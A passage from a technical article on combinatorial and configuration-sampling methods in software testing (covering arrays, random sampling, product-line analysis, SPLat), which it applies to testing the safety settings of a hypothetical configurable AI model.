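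An experiment with planted faults avoids this problem, because the researchers know about every fault whether or not anyone has run into it. The aircraft collision-avoidance module that Lei and colleagues used to try out their array generator comes with 41 faulty versions, most with a single small change such as ">" in place of ">=". In their 2008 article, Kuhn and colleagues report that testing all pairs caught 53% of the faults, and that catching all of them took five-way combinations. Planted faults may differ from natural ones, and this is one small module. But pairwise testing caught a much smaller share of faults here than in any of the four sets of reports, as one would expect if reports favour simple failures. The five-way result supports the broader claim that a handful of conditions is enough.

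The counts are rough and can be too high or too low. People who reported Apache failures often listed their whole configuration, including settings that probably had nothing to do with the failure, which inflates the count. A Mozilla report might name one function as the trigger when that function sets several conditions internally, which makes the count too low.

A bigger difficulty is that a condition in these studies need not be a setting. It can be a value a user typed, the contents of a web page or the speed of a rocket. The fitness coach's unsafe answer needs medical mode on, persona on, and a distressed person asking about a dose, which makes at least three conditions in NIST's terms. Only the two settings belong in the array, so the prompts have to supply the rest. Low numbers in the table are therefore encouraging about settings, because a failure can't involve more settings than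 conditions, but they don't justify a small or bland set of prompts. Researchers who studied configuration faults in C programs and in JHipster, a generator of web applications, counted only settings.

The tester also has to think of the right conditions to include as columns in the array. Kuhn and Reilly found that the same condition often appeared in several Apache bug reports, while almost every condition in the Mozilla reports was unique, so a tester drawing up an array for Mozilla would have had to guess hundreds of conditions. An ordinary array also leaves out the order of events. The Mars Pathfinder lander failed after a complex series of events locked up its critical processes, and an assistant with memory switched on could also fail because of something that happened three conversations earlier.

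The maximum of six settings comes from about 800 failures, the total across the four sets of reports in the table. If all of them were classifiable and were a fair sample of failures in general, finding none above six would mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.4% of failures need seven or more settings, which would be reassuring for most purposes. But the sample isn't fair, for the reasons above, and it contains no AI models.

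Whether the pattern carries over to AI depends partly on why it exists. Kacker and Kuhn's *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* closely reproduces the pattern from two assumptions, one about how many conditions programmers put into the branches of their code ("if this and that, then ...") and one about which combinations have already been tested. The assistant's filters and permissions are code of this kind, so it is plausible that their failures also depend on only a few settings. Teen mode, medical mode and persona reach the model as text, and the model does not combine them through a list of branches. Its failures might still depend on only a few instructions at once, but showing that would require evidence from models.

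### Whether pairwise tests beat random ones

Even if most failures need only two settings, an evaluator may not need to build a pairwise array, because a random list of the same length might find just as many. *Pairwise Testing* (Bach and Schroeder, 2006) makes this comparison as part of its case against the hype around the technique. Schroeder, Bolaki and Gopu (2004) had already tested it by experiment in *Comparing the fault detection effectiveness of n-way and random test suites*. They planted faults in software, tested it with greedily built arrays and with random lists, and found no significant difference, because the random lists contained nearly the same combinations as the arrays.

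Hamlet and Taylor (1990) had already reported a similar result in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*. Testers who sorted a program's inputs into classes and tested each class seemed to gain little over testers who sampled inputs at random.

How much a random list misses depends mainly on the number of values per setting. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei compared random lists with arrays of many sizes in *Combinatorial and Random Testing Effectiveness for a Grid Computer Simulator*. The table shows their results for ten settings.

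| Values per setting | Strength | Rows in the array | Combinations covered by as many random rows | Random rows needed to cover all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 94.1% | 18 |
| 4 | 2 | 30 | 84.6% | 145 |
| 10 | 2 | 172 | 82.1% | 808 |
| 2 | 4 | 42 | 93.2% | 150 |
| 4 | 4 | 657 | 92.3% | 2,256 |
| 10 | 4 | 29,231 | 94.6% | 137,590 |

With on/off settings, the random list misses only about one pair in 17. In one of Schroeder's two test programs, 16 of the 18 variables were on/off, and in the other, 18 of the 19 had two or three values, so his experiment gave random testing close to its best conditions. Random testing also does better when the array it is compared with is longer than necessary. The generator used ten rows for ten on/off settings, although six are enough, so the random list got four extra rows too. Six random rows would contain only 82% of the pairs.

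The ten-setting assistant has both kinds of setting, and how the array compares with random draws depends on the failure. Medical mode and persona are on together in two of every nine deployable configurations, so 17 configurations drawn at random would include that pair 98.6% of the time. The array therefore had little advantage for the fitness coach. A particular pair of filter strengths, such as violence Low with hate Off, occurs in one configuration in 16, and 17 random draws miss it a third of the time. Teen mode with the violence filter Off is rarer still, because the product's constraints leave teen mode on in only one deployable configuration in nine. Seventeen random draws would miss that pair 62% of the time, which makes uniform random sampling an unreliable way to test age protections.

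Small gaps in coverage also matter more when a product has several faults. If a random list contains 99% of the combinations and the product has 20 independent failures, each with its own trigger, the chance that the list contains all 20 triggers is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

Kuhn and colleagues then put both methods to work on a real program, in an experiment that they published a second time through NASA. Simured is a simulator of computer networks with 14 settings, most of which they tried at four values. Some configurations make the simulated network deadlock, which means that its parts wait for each other forever. Deadlock is easy to detect, so grading wasn't a problem. They ran arrays of strengths two, three and four, each at five run lengths, and compared them with random lists of the same size, eight for each combination of strength and run length. Averaged over the five run lengths,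 the results were:

| Strength | Configurations | Deadlocks found by the array | Deadlocks found by random lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 161 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 752 | 14 | 11.7 |

Kuhn and colleagues concluded that random testing found more deadlocks than the pairwise array, about as many as the strength-three array, and fewer than the strength-four array. Both of the differences they call significant look less solid than they claim. The five runs at each strength used the same array, yet the significance test treated them as five independent pieces of evidence. Deadlocks occurred in about 2% of runs. At that rate, a random list of 28 configurations contains no deadlocks more than half the time, so it is unremarkable that the pairwise array found none. The strength-four array found 2.3 more deadlocks than random testing, but the count would typically vary by three or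 four from one random list to the next.

They explained the pairwise result by saying that the random lists missed some pairs but contained more of the larger combinations, with 50% of the four-way ones against 43% for the array. These percentages can't be right as stated, because 28 configurations of these settings can contain at most about 18% of the four-way combinations. The idea behind the explanation is sound, though. A generator that fills the "any" cells of an array with the same value every time misses a chance to cover larger combinations. Kuhn and colleagues recommend filling those cells with random values, which adds no configurations.

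*Random vs. Combinatorial Methods for Discrete Event Simulation*, the NASA version by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, reports in its abstract that matching the coverage of four-way arrays takes about 3.2 times as many random tests, averaged over 20 array sizes. This ratio applies to covering every four-way combination, not to finding the same deadlocks. Most of the extra tests are spent on the last few combinations, which random tests keep missing.

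That is also the main point of the dispute. An evaluator who only wants to find failures loses little by skipping the last few percent of combinations, so Schroeder's result is what one would expect. But claiming that every pair has been run requires a covering array or several times as many random tests. Random tests can instead support a claim about the failure rate. If 60 configurations drawn at random from the deployable ones all pass, and would pass again if rerun, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of deployable configurations fail, without assuming anything about how many settings it takes to trigger a failure.

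Other comparisons of arrays and random lists have had conflicting results, which Ghandehari, Czerwonka and colleagues (2014) gave as their reason for running another. *Combinatorial testing, random testing, and adaptive random testing* (2015) helps to reconcile them by separating the strength of the array from the number of settings the failure needs. When the two were equal, arrays beat random lists by 10 to 30 percent. When the failure needed fewer settings than the array's strength, the gap shrank, since a random list of the same length would probably find the failure too. When the failure needed more, the array might have no advantage. For the assistant's filters, 17 rows, whether chosen or random, can contain at most 17 of the 64 combinations of three filters.

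A covering array is most worth building when settings have many values, when constraints make some values rare, and when the number of settings it takes to trigger the failures of concern is close to the array's strength. With a dozen on/off switches and no constraints, a somewhat longer random list of configurations will probably find as many failures.

### Whether coverage predicts the failures found

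Some testers had a more practical complaint. In DevelopSense's *Pairwise Testing* (2007), a consultant who had earlier written a paper recommending the technique describes preparing a careful pairwise table for a project that was a year late. A senior manager said the table would impress the auditors. The consultant then realised he hadn't yet tried the product, which turned out to be so broken that the table was a waste of time. A reader replied that pairwise tests are still useful, for instance in agreeing on a budget, but that testers often set up a combination and then don't use the system long enough to find faults. The equivalent mistake with an AI model would be to cover every pair of settings but test them with only a few easy prompts.

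A coverage figure shown to auditors should at least be related to the number of failures found. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, checked for this relationship in eight open-source programs. They built 295,624 lists of 2 to 50 tests, some at random and the rest by a method that repeatedly draws 30 candidates and keeps the one least like the tests already chosen. For each list, they calculated several coverage and diversity measures and counted how many known faults the list exposed. For five small utilities, such as grep and gzip, the faults were artificial changes to the code. For Drupal (a website manager), BusyBox (a set of Unix tools) and the Linux kernel, they used real faults that the developers had confirmed and fixed.

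Qin and colleagues conclude that the share of value combinations in a list is a valid predictor of how many faults the list finds. The strict count, which includes only the setting combinations a list completes, usually predicted faults less well. In one grep scenario, the strict count had no relation to the number of faults found, while the share of value combinations had an R² of 0.92 for random lists, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect straight-line relation. Short lists rarely complete any group of settings, so their strict count stays at or near zero whether they are good or bad. This is a reason to report the share of value combinations when comparing incomplete lists, and to keep the strict count for claims of complete coverage.

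R² varied a lot around the average from program to program. For random lists, R² for the share of value combinations reached 0.95 in another grep scenario, but it was 0.04 in a gzip scenario and zero in one for the text editor sed. R² also changed with how many of a program's settings the researchers included in the model. For Drupal, it was 0.68 with the first 40% of settings included and the rest left at their defaults, and 0.82 with all of them included. For BusyBox, it rose from 0.36 to 0.59. When Qin and colleagues left out settings, they also dropped the faults this made undetectable, so the two figures for each program don't cover quite the same faults.

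Some of the correlation between the combinations a list covers and the faults it finds was almost bound to appear. The real faults in Drupal, BusyBox and Linux came from a database that defines each fault by the value combinations that trigger it, and a list counts as finding a fault if it contains one of those combinations. A list with more combinations will therefore tend to find more faults. Longer lists also contain more combinations and find more faults, so length alone may account for some of the correlation. The artificial faults are a fairer test because the researchers had to run the programs to find them, and the five utilities with these faults produced both the highest and the lowest correlations. Coverage could therefore be a good guide or almost useless for comparing two lists for an AI product, and an evaluator would have to collect some failures from that product to know which.

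## Choosing test configurations for product lines

NIST's counts included triggers other than settings. Research on *product lines* focuses on settings. A product line is a family of programs that developers build from shared code by switching features on and off. The Linux kernel, for example, has more than 12,000 options, and every device maker chooses its own combination. Few of those options are independent, so this research also deals with constraints on which options can be combined.

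### From settings to a formula

A *feature model* is a formal list of a product line's features and the constraints among them, usually drawn as a tree. *A Classification of Product Sampling for Software Product Lines* (Varshosaz, Al-Hajjaji and colleagues, 2018) uses a small family of elevators as its example. Every elevator runs in either first-come-first-served mode or Sabbath mode. Call buttons are either directed or undirected, and they are required in first-come-first-served mode but optional in Sabbath mode. This gives two button arrangements for first-come-first-served mode and three for Sabbath mode. Each of these five combinations comes with or without a service function, which makes ten valid products. The example code also contains an interaction failure. An elevator that combines first-come-first-served mode with undirected buttons doesn't compile, because that mode calls a function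 that exists only with directed buttons.

The ten-setting assistant has a shallow tree. Its four filters are mandatory, with four alternative strengths each, and its six switches are optional. Two constraints link the branches: teen mode requires the sexual-content filter at High, and it excludes medical mode. With ¬ for "not", ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and", they become

(¬Teen ∨ SexualHigh) ∧ (¬Teen ∨ ¬Medical).

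Each bracket is a *clause*, and at least one of its parts must be true. If teen mode is off, both clauses hold whatever the other settings are. If it is on, the sexual-content filter must be at High and medical mode must be off. The complete formula also needs clauses that give each filter exactly one strength. In total, it has 30 clauses over 22 yes/no variables.

Without the constraints, there would be 348 pairs of values: 96 between two filters, 192 between a filter and a switch, and 60 between two switches. The formula rules out four of them, leaving the 344 valid pairs. Teen mode can't be on with medical mode, or with the sexual-content filter at Off, Low or Medium.

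In this case the forbidden pairs are easy to read off the rules. But suppose the supplier added a rule that memory must be off whenever the sexual-content filter is at High. Teen mode and memory could then never be on together, although no single rule mentions both. A generator that doesn't detect this will repeatedly attempt to cover a pair that can't exist.

### Why an array has to respect the constraints

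If the assistant had no constraints, 16 rows could contain all 348 pairs. But at least three of those rows would combine teen mode with a sexual-content filter below High, a configuration customers can't run. Each row holds six pairs of filter strengths, and each of those pairs occurs in only one row, so dropping three rows would lose 18 pairs of filter strengths that customers can use.

Running the invalid rows anyway may be worse. Teen mode forces the sexual-content filter to High, so a row that specifies Low runs at High. The test record would list nine pairs that include Low, even though none of them ran.

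A *satisfiability solver* repairs this. Given a formula, it either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. Fekete, Keldenich and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Heuristics and Exact Methods for Pairwise Interaction Sampling*, build their first list of configurations with a modified solver, roughly as follows:

1. Take a pair that no row contains yet and try to add it to a partly filled row.
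2. Work out what the formula now forces. Adding teen mode, for example, sets the sexual-content filter to High and medical mode to off.
3. If this contradicts something already in the row, undo it and try another row.
4. If no row can take the pair, start a new row with it. If that fails too, the pair is impossible, so remove it from the list of pairs to cover.
5. Once every pair has a row or has been ruled out, fill the blank cells with values that satisfy the formula.

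Filling the blanks sometimes changes earlier cells and removes a pair that was already covered. When that happens, the program returns to the first step. Every row in the finished list is deployable, and the list contains every valid pair.

### Five rules for choosing configurations

A covering array is one of several ways to choose configurations. Researchers often compare it with three simpler rules and with random sampling.

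| Rule | Configurations to run | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One on | Each option on in turn, the others off | Those that need two options on |
| One off | Each option off in turn, the others on | Those that need two options off |
| All on and all off | Two | Those that need one option on and another off |
| t-wise | A covering array of strength t | Those that need more than t options |
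| Uniform random | Any number, with every valid configuration equally likely | Those that need a rare combination |

Constraints make the first three rules ambiguous. The assistant can't have all six switches on, because teen mode excludes medical mode. It can have five on, with either teen mode or medical mode off. Only the configuration without teen mode would reveal the fitness coach's unsafe answer, so whether "all on" finds it depends on which of the two configurations the tester picks.

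Uniform random sampling is also difficult. If an evaluator tosses a coin for teen mode and then fills in the other settings, about half the sample will have teen mode on, although only one in nine deployable configurations does. One correct method uses counts of the formula's solutions to set the probabilities. Of the assistant's 9,216 deployable configurations, 1,024 have teen mode on, so the program turns it on with probability 1,024/9,216. It then repeats the count for the next setting, given the choice already made.

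*Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (Zeyen, Cordy and colleagues, 2025) reports statistical tests of seven sampling programs, of which only UniGen3 passed as uniform. SPUR failed even though its method is guaranteed in theory to be uniform, a guarantee that can't rule out mistakes in the code. This matters because claims about failure rates usually assume a uniform sample. With only 9,216 configurations, an evaluator can avoid the problem by listing them all and picking rows at random.

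Even a good random sample can miss many pairs when constraints make some values rare. *High T-Wise Coverage From Uniform Sampling* (Heß, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) compared samplers on 49 real feature models. SPUR's random samples averaged 982 configurations and contained 89% of the valid pairs. YASA, which builds covering arrays, reached 99.98% with an average of 272 configurations.

### 135 known faults in C programs

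In *A Comparison of 10 Sampling Algorithms for Configurable Systems* (2016), Medeiros, Kästner and colleagues compared such rules on 135 known faults they had collected from 24 open-source C systems, including Linux and the Apache web server. Developers had found and fixed some of the faults, and tools that analyse all configurations at once had found others, so the collection didn't favour any sampling rule, though it may lean towards popular configurations.

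A typical fault comes from Libpng, a library for PNG images. One option includes the code that handles split images, and another includes the declaration of a variable that the code uses. If the first is on and the second is off, the program doesn't compile. Testing once with every option on and once with every option off misses this fault, but turning on only one option at a time, or turning off only one at a time, finds it.

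The ten algorithms were t-wise sampling at strengths two to six, the three simple rules, random sampling, and statement coverage, which includes every optional block of code at least once. Medeiros and colleagues counted a fault as found if the list contained a configuration with that fault, without running the programs. This assumes a perfect grader.

Of the 135 faults, 75 depended on one option and 38 on two, together almost 84%. Another 12 depended on three options, four on four, three on five, and two on six, and one appeared only when seven options were all off. Unlike the NIST figures, these count only configuration options, and they still show that most faults depend on very few.

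Every algorithm found at least two thirds of the faults. Statement coverage did worst, missing 45 faults. The three simple rules found 78% to 80%, random sampling averaged 92%, and all the t-wise lists found more than 92%. The t-wise lists of strengths five and six found every fault, including those that depended on combinations of more options than the lists were guaranteed to cover.

Testing all-on and all-off does well with just two configurations because of the kinds of fault in the collection. In 105 of the 135 cases, the options involved all had to be on, or all had to be off, for the fault to appear. The other 30 needed a mixture. Medeiros and colleagues ranked the algorithms by the number of configurations run per fault found. All-on and all-off came first, pairwise second and six-wise last.

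These results depended on favourable assumptions. The algorithms ignored constraints and chose separate configurations for each source file, which usually depends on only a few options. In a second study, Medeiros and colleagues dropped these assumptions one at a time for 47 faults in Linux and BusyBox. They chose these two systems because their constraints were known (293,826 clauses for Linux and 615 for BusyBox).

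Many of the configurations from the first study were invalid. Only 24% of those chosen at random and 43% of those from all on and all off obeyed the constraints. When the algorithms had to obey the constraints, pairwise sampling found 33 of the 47 faults instead of 39, and it needed 30 configurations per file instead of fewer than three. It missed faults that a true pairwise array would have caught, because the generator didn't cover every valid pair. Pairwise sampling dropped to fifth in the ranking, while all on and all off stayed first. Three-wise sampling of Linux ran out of memory on a machine with 120 GB.

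Choosing configurations for the whole system instead of file by file ruled out even more algorithms. Medeiros and colleagues couldn't produce a t-wise list of any strength or a statement-coverage list. One on and one off grew from fewer than two configurations per file to almost 8,000 for the system, but found all seven faults in a further set that spanned several files. All on and all off found five of these, and random sampling found four.

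Medeiros and colleagues recommend simple rules such as all on and all off under these realistic conditions. This advice suits systems with thousands of options, but a solver can easily handle the constraints of a product with ten settings. The drop in pairwise results is more relevant to AI evaluators because it shows that a sampling rule can look better than it is if its evaluation includes configurations that nobody can run.

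Another result makes the low option counts less reassuring. Many Linux source files are included in the program only when particular options are on. When Medeiros and colleagues counted those options too, the share of faults that needed only one option fell from 40% to 17%, even though the faults were the same. Similarly, if a supplier offered medical mode only in certain regions, the fitness coach's failure would depend on three settings instead of two.

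### Every configuration of JHipster

JHipster generates web applications from a user's choices, such as the database, login method and build tool. In *Test them all, is it worth it?*, Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017) wrote a feature model for one version of JHipster by reading its source code, and found 162,508 valid configurations. They reduced this to 26,256 by leaving out some configurations, such as those that used the proprietary Oracle database, and making a few other changes. They built and tested all 26,256 on 80 machines over four nights. Two people had spent four months preparing the test system.

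Of the 26,256 configurations, 9,376 (35.7%) failed to compile or build. Halin and colleagues searched the results for combinations of options that always led to failure and found six distinct faults.

| Combination that fails | Settings involved | Failed configurations |
|---|---|---|
| MariaDB database, Gradle build tool | 2 | 3,519 |
| UAA login server, Docker packaging | 2 | 1,703 |
| UAA login server, Ehcache data cache | 2 | 1,667 |
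| MariaDB, single-program application, no search engine, Docker | 4 | 1,468 |
| OAuth2 login, SQL database | 2 | 649 |
| MongoDB database, login through social networks | 2 | 128 |

The causes were mostly small omissions. The MariaDB and Gradle fault, for example, came from one missing entry in a template file. The counts in the table add up to 9,134, or 97.4% of the failures, although the paper gives 99.1%. Halin and colleagues traced the other 242 failures to problems in their own test environment, including network trouble, so they aren't evidence of a seventh fault in JHipster.

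With the full results in hand, they could score any list of configurations exactly. Decimals in the next table are averages over repeated draws.

| Rule | Configurations | Faults found, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| All on and all off | 2 | 0.7 |
| JHipster developers' own list | 12 | 0 |
| Random | 12 | 2.7 |
| One off | 34 | 2.4 |
| One on | 34 | 3.1 |
| Pairwise | 41 | 5 |
| Random | 41 | 4.5 |
| Three-wise | 126 | 6 |
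| Random | 126 | 5.3 |
| Four-wise | 374 | 6 |
| Random | 374 | 5.6 |

The developers had chosen their 12 configurations largely by popularity. That protected most users from new bugs, but it left out less common choices such as Gradle, which fewer than 20% of installations used. An AI supplier that tests only its customers' most popular configurations would likewise miss failures that occur only with options those configurations leave out.

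The simple rules did far worse on JHipster than on the C programs. None of JHipster's faults depended on a single option, whereas more than half of the C faults did. Many of JHipster's choices are also between alternatives, such as one database or another, so no configuration can have every option on. Halin and colleagues found 574 configurations that tied for the most options on or off. The ones their solver returned first revealed no faults, and all 574 together revealed only two. The assistant's filters are also choices between alternatives, so JHipster is probably the better guide to how these rules would perform on the assistant.

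The three-wise array found all six faults with 126 configurations, less than half a percent of the total. It was guaranteed to find only the five that involved two settings. It found the four-setting fault by chance, but that combination occurs in 5.6% of configurations, so a random list of 126 would almost certainly include it too. The array's main advantage over a random list was with the rarest fault, MongoDB with social login. Any pairwise or three-wise array must contain that pair, whereas a random list of 126 would include it less than half the time.

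This is stronger evidence than a score against a list of reported bugs. If a sampling rule finds 92% of the known faults in a program, we still don't know what share of all its faults the rule finds, because the unnoticed ones may be the kind it misses. Halin and colleagues had a result for every configuration, so they could tell that 126 were enough and what share of configurations failed, neither of which can be worked out from a bug list.

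In this case, though, a bug list would have been a good substitute. Halin and colleagues deliberately didn't report the six faults they found, but users or developers reported all of them anyway. The last fault the developers fixed was the four-setting one, more than three months after the release.

Even when every configuration is tested, the results depend on the quality of the tests. JHipster's tests ran on average 45% of the Java code and 32% of the JavaScript, and a fault that didn't break the build would have gone unnoticed. One fault can also hide another, as in a small program by Heß and colleagues whose options are sandwich toppings. Selecting cheese without ham stops the program from compiling, and selecting cheese without mushrooms makes it divide by zero. Selecting cheese alone reveals only the compilation fault, because the program never runs.

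The assistant has about a third as many deployable configurations as JHipster, so an AI supplier could attempt something similar. At eight seconds per response, 80 machines would need about four weeks for all 23 million responses. This would be worth doing once to learn which sampling rule works best for the product, though the results would be failure rates rather than passes and failures.

### Provably small lists and the limits of scale

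For a long time, researchers could shorten lists of configurations but couldn't tell how much shorter they could get. Krupke, Perk and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *How Low Can We Go?* with SampLNS, a program they tested on 47 small and medium-sized systems. It removes some configurations from a list and uses a solver to look for a smaller set that covers the pairs of settings left uncovered. At the same time, it calculates a lower bound on the list's length.

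The minimum comes from finding pairs of values that can't occur in the same configuration. Each of them needs a row of its own. For the assistant, 17 such pairs are:

- the 12 pairs that combine a violence strength with the sexual-content filter at Off, Low or Medium
- the four pairs that combine a violence strength with teen mode on
- the pair with the sexual-content filter at High and teen mode off

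No two of these can share a row, because teen mode forces the sexual-content filter to High. This confirms that the assistant's 17-row array is as short as possible.

Fekete and colleagues improved on this with a program called Sammy. On 55 benchmark systems, Sammy found a provably shortest pairwise list for 85% within an hour on an ordinary desktop computer, compared with 58% for SampLNS. It also solved the four largest systems, which have up to about 500 million valid pairs. Earlier programs couldn't produce any list for these in three hours. Sammy therefore mostly removes the difficulty that Medeiros and colleagues had in 2016 with pairwise lists for large systems.

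Higher strengths are still hard to cover. Sammy handles only pairs, and Fekete and colleagues call strength three and above "a major open question". Other generators reach strength three on medium-sized systems. Pett, Thüm and colleagues (2024) report in *MulTi-Wise Sampling* that YASA took about an hour to produce a three-wise list of 196 configurations for BusyBox. *SeqTG* (2026) treats the task as a series of optimisation problems and produced the shortest list, or tied for it, in 99% of heavily constrained test cases.

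Pett and colleagues also reduce the number of configurations by covering critical features at a higher strength than the rest. Unlike the mixed-strength arrays that AETG builds, their method doesn't try to cover combinations of features from different groups. If an evaluator put medical mode in one group and persona in another, the list might not include any configuration with both turned on.

For a product with ten settings, generating the list is easy, and most of the effort goes into running and grading the responses. An evaluator who can test only ten configurations needs the ten that together cover the most pairs, which is a different problem from finding the shortest list that covers every pair. Fekete and colleagues suggest this problem for future work.

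## Analysing all configurations at once instead of sampling them

Even a well-chosen list leaves thousands of configurations untested. For some kinds of fault, a tester can avoid choosing configurations by analysing the shared code they are all built from. That code is far smaller than the set of programs it can produce, and the tester can draw conclusions about all of them from it. How much of an AI product this can cover depends on which settings act through code and which act through text that a model reads.

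### One product, one feature or the whole family

*A Classification and Survey of Analysis Strategies for Software Product Lines* (Thüm, Apel and colleagues, 2014) sorts 123 research articles by what their analyses examine. A *product-based* analysis builds configurations and examines them one at a time. A *feature-based* analysis examines the code of each feature alone. A *family-based* analysis examines the code of all the features together, along with the feature model.

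Their example is a small program that stores data. Each product uses either a version that holds a single object or one that holds many. An optional access-control feature lets a user seal the store, after which nobody should be able to read it. These choices make four products, and the one that combines the many-object version with access control is faulty. Access control guards the function that reads one object, but not the many-object version's second function, which reads everything.

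A product-based analysis finds this fault if it builds the faulty product. It finds every fault that the underlying method can find in a single program if it builds all four products. If it builds only a sample, the faults it reports are real, but it may miss others.

A feature-based analysis can't find the fault, because the unguarded function belongs to a different feature. It can prove only properties that no other feature can break, such as correct syntax. It needs just one analysis per feature, and the results still hold when someone adds a new feature, but it can't detect interaction failures. Thüm and colleagues mention a classic case from telephone systems, where call forwarding and call waiting both work alone, but nobody has defined what should happen when both are on and a call arrives at a busy line.

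A family-based analysis covers all four products at once. *Variability-Aware Static Analysis at Scale* describes the results as equivalent to those of analysing every configuration separately. This guarantee covers only the kind of fault the analysis looks for. A type checker, which looks for errors such as calls to functions that don't exist, would pass the leaky store because the code is well formed. Finding the leak requires a formal statement that nobody can read a sealed store, and a tool that can check the code against it.

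### How one pass covers every configuration

Before an ordinary C compiler checks a program, a tool called a preprocessor deletes the code that the chosen configuration leaves out. A family-based checker keeps all the code and gives each fragment a *presence condition*, a formula that is true in exactly the configurations that include the fragment. The Libpng fault that Medeiros and colleagues use as their example illustrates this method. It involves two configuration options, SPLT and POINTER, and a variable named p.

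| Code fragment | Presence condition |
|---|---|
| Declaration of p | SPLT ∧ POINTER |
| First place that uses p | SPLT ∧ POINTER |
| Second place that uses p | SPLT ∧ ¬POINTER |

Using p is an error in any configuration that includes the use but not the declaration. For each use, the checker therefore gives a satisfiability solver the formula

feature model ∧ (condition of the use) ∧ ¬(condition of the declaration).

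The last two parts of the first use's formula contradict each other, so no configuration makes it true, and the use is safe in every configuration. The second use's formula is true when SPLT is on and POINTER is off. The solver returns that configuration, and the checker reports that it won't compile. If Libpng's rules required POINTER whenever SPLT is on, the second formula would have no solution either.

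The work depends on how many fragments refer to each other, and hardly at all on the number of configurations. Adding twenty unrelated options would multiply the number of configurations by about a million without changing either formula.

Thüm and colleagues collected measurements of the savings. Analysing data flow through a whole family of programs at once was, on average, three times as fast as analysing each product separately, and almost eight times as fast when the time to generate and compile the products was included. Proving a family of bank-account programs correct took 85% less computing time. These families were small enough to analyse product by product, and the savings should grow with the number of products. One family-based tool found 1,776 defects in the Linux kernel in 15 minutes, all of them dead code or superfluous conditions. In another comparison, on large C programs,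 family-based analysis was faster than every sampling strategy tested, including pairwise, except checking a single configuration with nearly everything switched on.

But developers have to write or adapt tools to handle presence conditions, the whole code base has to fit in memory, and every feature has to be known in advance. A small change to the code can also require repeating the entire analysis. Vieira, Alves and Teixeira (2025) address this by storing intermediate results and reusing them for the next version.

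### Following every variant through the same behaviour

A *model checker* explores every state that a model of a system can reach and looks for forbidden ones. *A Decade of Featured Transition Systems* (Cordy, Devroey and colleagues, 2019) describes how to do this for a whole family of system variants. A transition system is a diagram of states and the steps between them. In a *featured* transition system, each step has a condition that determines which variants can take it.

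Their example is a vending machine with 12 variants. It sells soda, tea or both, the drinks are free or paid for, and customers may or may not be able to cancel. The search starts with all 12 variants in the first state and keeps track of which variants can follow each path. For instance, only the six variants that charge can take the "pay" step. If the search has already explored the drink-choosing state for these six and then reaches it by the free route, it continues only for the six free variants. The search splits a group of variants only where their behaviour differs. When it reaches a forbidden state, it identifies which variants can get there.

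Cordy and colleagues report that this reduces the effort by "several orders of magnitude". By contrast, they note, the exhaustive test of JHipster took 4,376 hours of computing. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the JHipster tests ran the real program, while a model checker proves properties of a diagram that the program may not match.

*Variational execution* runs the program itself. A special interpreter stores alternative values side by side, such as a time limit of 10 seconds if browsing is on and 5 if it is off. When all configurations share an instruction, the interpreter executes it only once. It splits the run where a setting changes which instruction comes next, and merges the branches when they meet again. In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues used it to look for conflicts among 50 WordPress plugins, and their interpreter could analyse all 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a quadrillion,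 within seven minutes.

### SPLat: skipping settings that a test never reads

Variational execution needs that special interpreter, and splitting and merging slow it down. Kim, Marinov and colleagues (2013), in *SPLat*, present a simpler method that needs only a way to set the settings and record when the program reads them. If a test never reads a setting, changing that setting can't change the result. SPLat works as follows:

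1. Run the test with every optional setting off, except where the constraints require one to be on, and record which settings the program reads, in order.
2. Count as covered every valid configuration that has the same values for those settings.
3. Go back to the last setting read that was off, turn it on, and run the test again.
4. Skip any choice that the solver shows to be invalid, and stop after trying both values of every setting read.

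Their example is a text editor with an optional menu bar, toolbar and word counter. At least one of the two bars must be present, which leaves six valid configurations. The test creates only the toolbar. With the toolbar off, the program reads no other setting, so one run covers both configurations without a toolbar. With the toolbar on, the program also reads the word-count setting, which takes two more runs. The test never reads the menu bar setting, so three runs cover all six configurations.

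Kim and colleagues tried SPLat on ten Java product lines. For each one, they prepared a test that depended on few configurations, another that depended on some, and a third that depended on most. The savings varied greatly.

| Program and test | Configurations SPLat ran | Seconds to run all valid configurations | Seconds with SPLat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notepad, few | 2 of 144 | 135.6 | 3.1 |
| Email, some | 30 of 40 | 48.9 | 37.0 |
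| Notepad, most | 144 of 144 | 153.4 | 153.1 |
| MinePump, most | 48 of 64 | 5.8 | 37.8 |

In seven of the ten programs, the most demanding test depended on every valid configuration, so SPLat could not skip any. In MinePump, a very small program, recording the reads took much longer than running the tests.

The researchers had written or adapted those tests for the experiment. The shopping site Groupon provided a more natural trial, with over 170 on/off settings and 19,703 existing tests. Of these, 11,711 (59%) read no settings, so a single run of each covered every configuration. Another 2,695 reached the limit of 16 configurations that Kim and colleagues had set to keep the running time reasonable. The tests that read the most settings read 43, and each could require up to 2⁴³ runs.

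A later paper by some of the same researchers, Souto, d'Amorim and Gheyi's *Balancing Soundness and Efficiency for Practical Testing of Configurable Systems*, shows how often this happens in a program whose settings affect almost everything. They applied SPLat to the GCC compiler, using only 50 of its hundreds of options. After a week, it had finished 202 of 3,557 tests (5.7%). It ran out of time even on two of eight small product lines. They therefore sampled from the configurations that a test can distinguish. This found all five crashes they already knew about in one GCC release and two new ones in a later release, but without SPLat's guarantee.

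The guarantee also assumes that each test has fixed inputs and that the tester can restore the program to the same starting state before every run. Otherwise, something other than the settings might cause a difference between two runs.

### What carries over to an AI assistant

The parts of an AI product that consist of ordinary code are well suited to these methods. This includes code that routes requests to models, resolves conflicts between settings, or compares ratings with thresholds. Suppose the ten-setting assistant determines its sexual-content filter in three steps. It takes the customer's choice, raises it to High if teen mode is on, and then, if persona is on, replaces it with a strength stored in the persona's file. An evaluator can ask a solver for any configuration in which

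Teen ∧ (final strength ≠ High).

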